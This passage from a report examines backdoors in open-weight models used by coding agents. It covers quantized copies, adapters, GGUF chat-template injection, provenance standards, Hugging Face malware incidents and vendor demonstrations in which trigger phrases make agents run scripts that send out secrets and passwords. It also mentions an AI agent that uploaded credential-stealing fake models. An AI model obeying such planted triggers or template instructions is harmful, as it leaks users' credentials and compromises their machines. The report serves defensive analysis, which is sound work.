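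Test results also go out of date. Syros and colleagues collected their training trajectories with one version of Claude Code and tested with another, and the two versions described different sets of tools to the model. An ordinary software update can change the conditions that a backdoor depends on. A company that tested its agent in spring may be running a noticeably different system by autumn, even if it never changed the model.

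### Copies and adapters

Volunteers and companies publish quantized copies of popular models, with the weights rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many local users run these copies, and that whoever makes one can also retrain it. They think a backdoor added at this stage would reach the most people.

A signature on the original model doesn't protect people who download someone else's quantized copy. Quantization changes nearly every weight, so the copy has a different checksum even if the person who made it was honest. Users are safest quantizing the signed original themselves, but they need enough storage and memory for the full-size model. If the conversion always gives the same result, a second person could also repeat it and check that the files match.

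An adapter, which is a small extra file, can change a model's behaviour even when the base model is exactly what its developer released and has a valid signature. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes using an adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. Checking only the base models would not reveal any of these backdoors.

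An attacker can also add instructions to a model file without changing its weights. Files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally, include a chat template, which is text that the software wraps around every prompt, and the instructions can go there. A record of origin should therefore cover the quantized file, every adapter and the template, as well as the name of the base model.

### Standards for recording a model's origin

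Several organisations are developing ways to keep such records. Zeng and colleagues mention AIBOM, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that began with photographs and other media and now also covers models, datasets and software. Both are meant to provide a signed list of where a model came from, which earlier versions it builds on and how people have trained it since.

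This is advice about keeping records, and neither organisation is a government regulator. Zeng and colleagues stress that a signed list doesn't show whether a model is safe. It also doesn't show what an agent should be allowed to do with the model. The list has to cover every step. If a developer signs a model and a stranger then quantizes it without adding to the list, the user has to trust the stranger.

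Government work on the subject has so far mostly helped researchers describe the problem. Matsuoka, for example, takes many of his terms from a classification of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST. Operators get most of their practical advice on running third-party weights in an agent from companies such as Microsoft and from the researchers who built the attacks.

### Evidence of real attacks

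In every case in the first table, researchers planted the backdoor in their own model. Matsuoka classes such experiments separately from confirmed incidents and warns against combining separate experiments and treating the result as an attack that has happened. In his review of evidence up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case in which a hidden backdoor had gone through every stage, from planting to large-scale destruction. Microsoft says it hasn't seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique.

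A security researcher found a similar case in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

Three of the five carried instructions for coding agents with shell access to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attack has all the parts of an agent backdoor, including an ordinary phrase as the trigger, a harmful command as the payload and a published model to carry it. But the instructions were in the chat template, so replacing the template removes them. The Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) adds that Düzgün could not determine what the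 script did.

The other two models had Windows spyware hidden in the same file as the weights. An update to the template on 26 November made the model begin its replies with a command that would unpack and start the spyware. Talking to the model could infect a computer only if a person or program then ran the command.

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. The two Windows models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the instruction to start it. The other 482 downloads were of the three models aimed at agents. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded them ran the model in an agent with shell access, or how many typed the trigger phrase. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one copy was still available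 through Ollama.

The scan found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, or about 1.5 per million, but that rate covers only what it could detect. Düzgün's tool examines templates and hidden programs without running the model, so it would have missed a backdoor in the weights. The results show that attackers already publish models meant to take over agents, but they can't be used to estimate how many weight backdoors exist.

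The theft of credentials through Hugging Face was a different kind of attack. According to ThreatRoundup, the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had uploaded fake models whose files contained a credential-stealing program but no weights. The program first ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

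### Demonstrations by security companies

Companies have also shown that the attack works in products people use. In 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that a trigger phrase made OpenAI's Codex agent run a script that sent a project's stored secrets to an attacker. Haryati and Zychlinski, who summarise the result, call it the most developed demonstration from industry. ProjectDiscovery reported that the trigger worked every time, that the script never ran on prompts without it, and that the training cost less than $50.

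These are a vendor's own figures, and perfect scores mean little without the number of trials. The claim is still plausible. Syros and colleagues' backdoors often worked in Codex CLI without any training for that harness, so a model trained for it could well do better. The low price also fits the short training in *SilentCall*.

A similar demonstration, Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, used the request "summarize today's meetings" as the trigger. When given that request, the model had the harness collect passwords and a transcript of the session and send them out. An office worker might type the request every morning, but anyone testing the model on ordinary office work might type it too.

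### How urgent the problem is

Security specialists disagree about how much alarm these results justify. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, who thinks Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He agrees that companies should prepare, but objects to the dramatic term "sleeper agent" for what he regards as a software supply chain attack.

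Kirkwood also doubts Microsoft's advice to use AI agents as auditors. He complains that Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and argues that finding experimental edits doesn't prove an auditor would find edits made by an attacker who had studied that auditor. The research paper does give detection and false-alarm rates for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. His second point stands, because the edited checkpoints weren't designed to evade the auditors.

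The cost would also be considerable. Faisal counts 226,310 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face. If an audit of each one took the full two hours that Zeng and colleagues allowed, the total would be

226,310 × 2 ≈ 453,000 hours,

or about 52 years of continuous work, although many audits could run at once. A false-alarm rate of 1% would add more than 2,000 harmless repositories for people to investigate. Auditing makes more sense for the few models that a company plans to give real authority.

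Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist at the same company, finds the research more worrying. ITPro reports that she accepts that hidden behaviour in software is an old problem, but thinks it matters more once companies let models run commands and handle sensitive information. She would treat a model like any other software and not trust it just because it behaved well in a test.

Kirkwood is right that nobody has shown a weight backdoor in use against a real agent, which is a good reason not to spend heavily on scanning for one. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety when the attack is hard to notice and few people look for it. The models Düzgün found also suggest that some attackers already want what a weight backdoor would give them.

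Most operators can decide which controls to adopt without settling this argument. Narrow permissions, separate credentials, restricted traffic and logs also limit the damage from prompt injection, poisoned memory and mistakes, which can all affect an agent with clean weights. A company that gives an agent access to its files and accounts therefore has reason to adopt these controls even if it never downloads a backdoored model.
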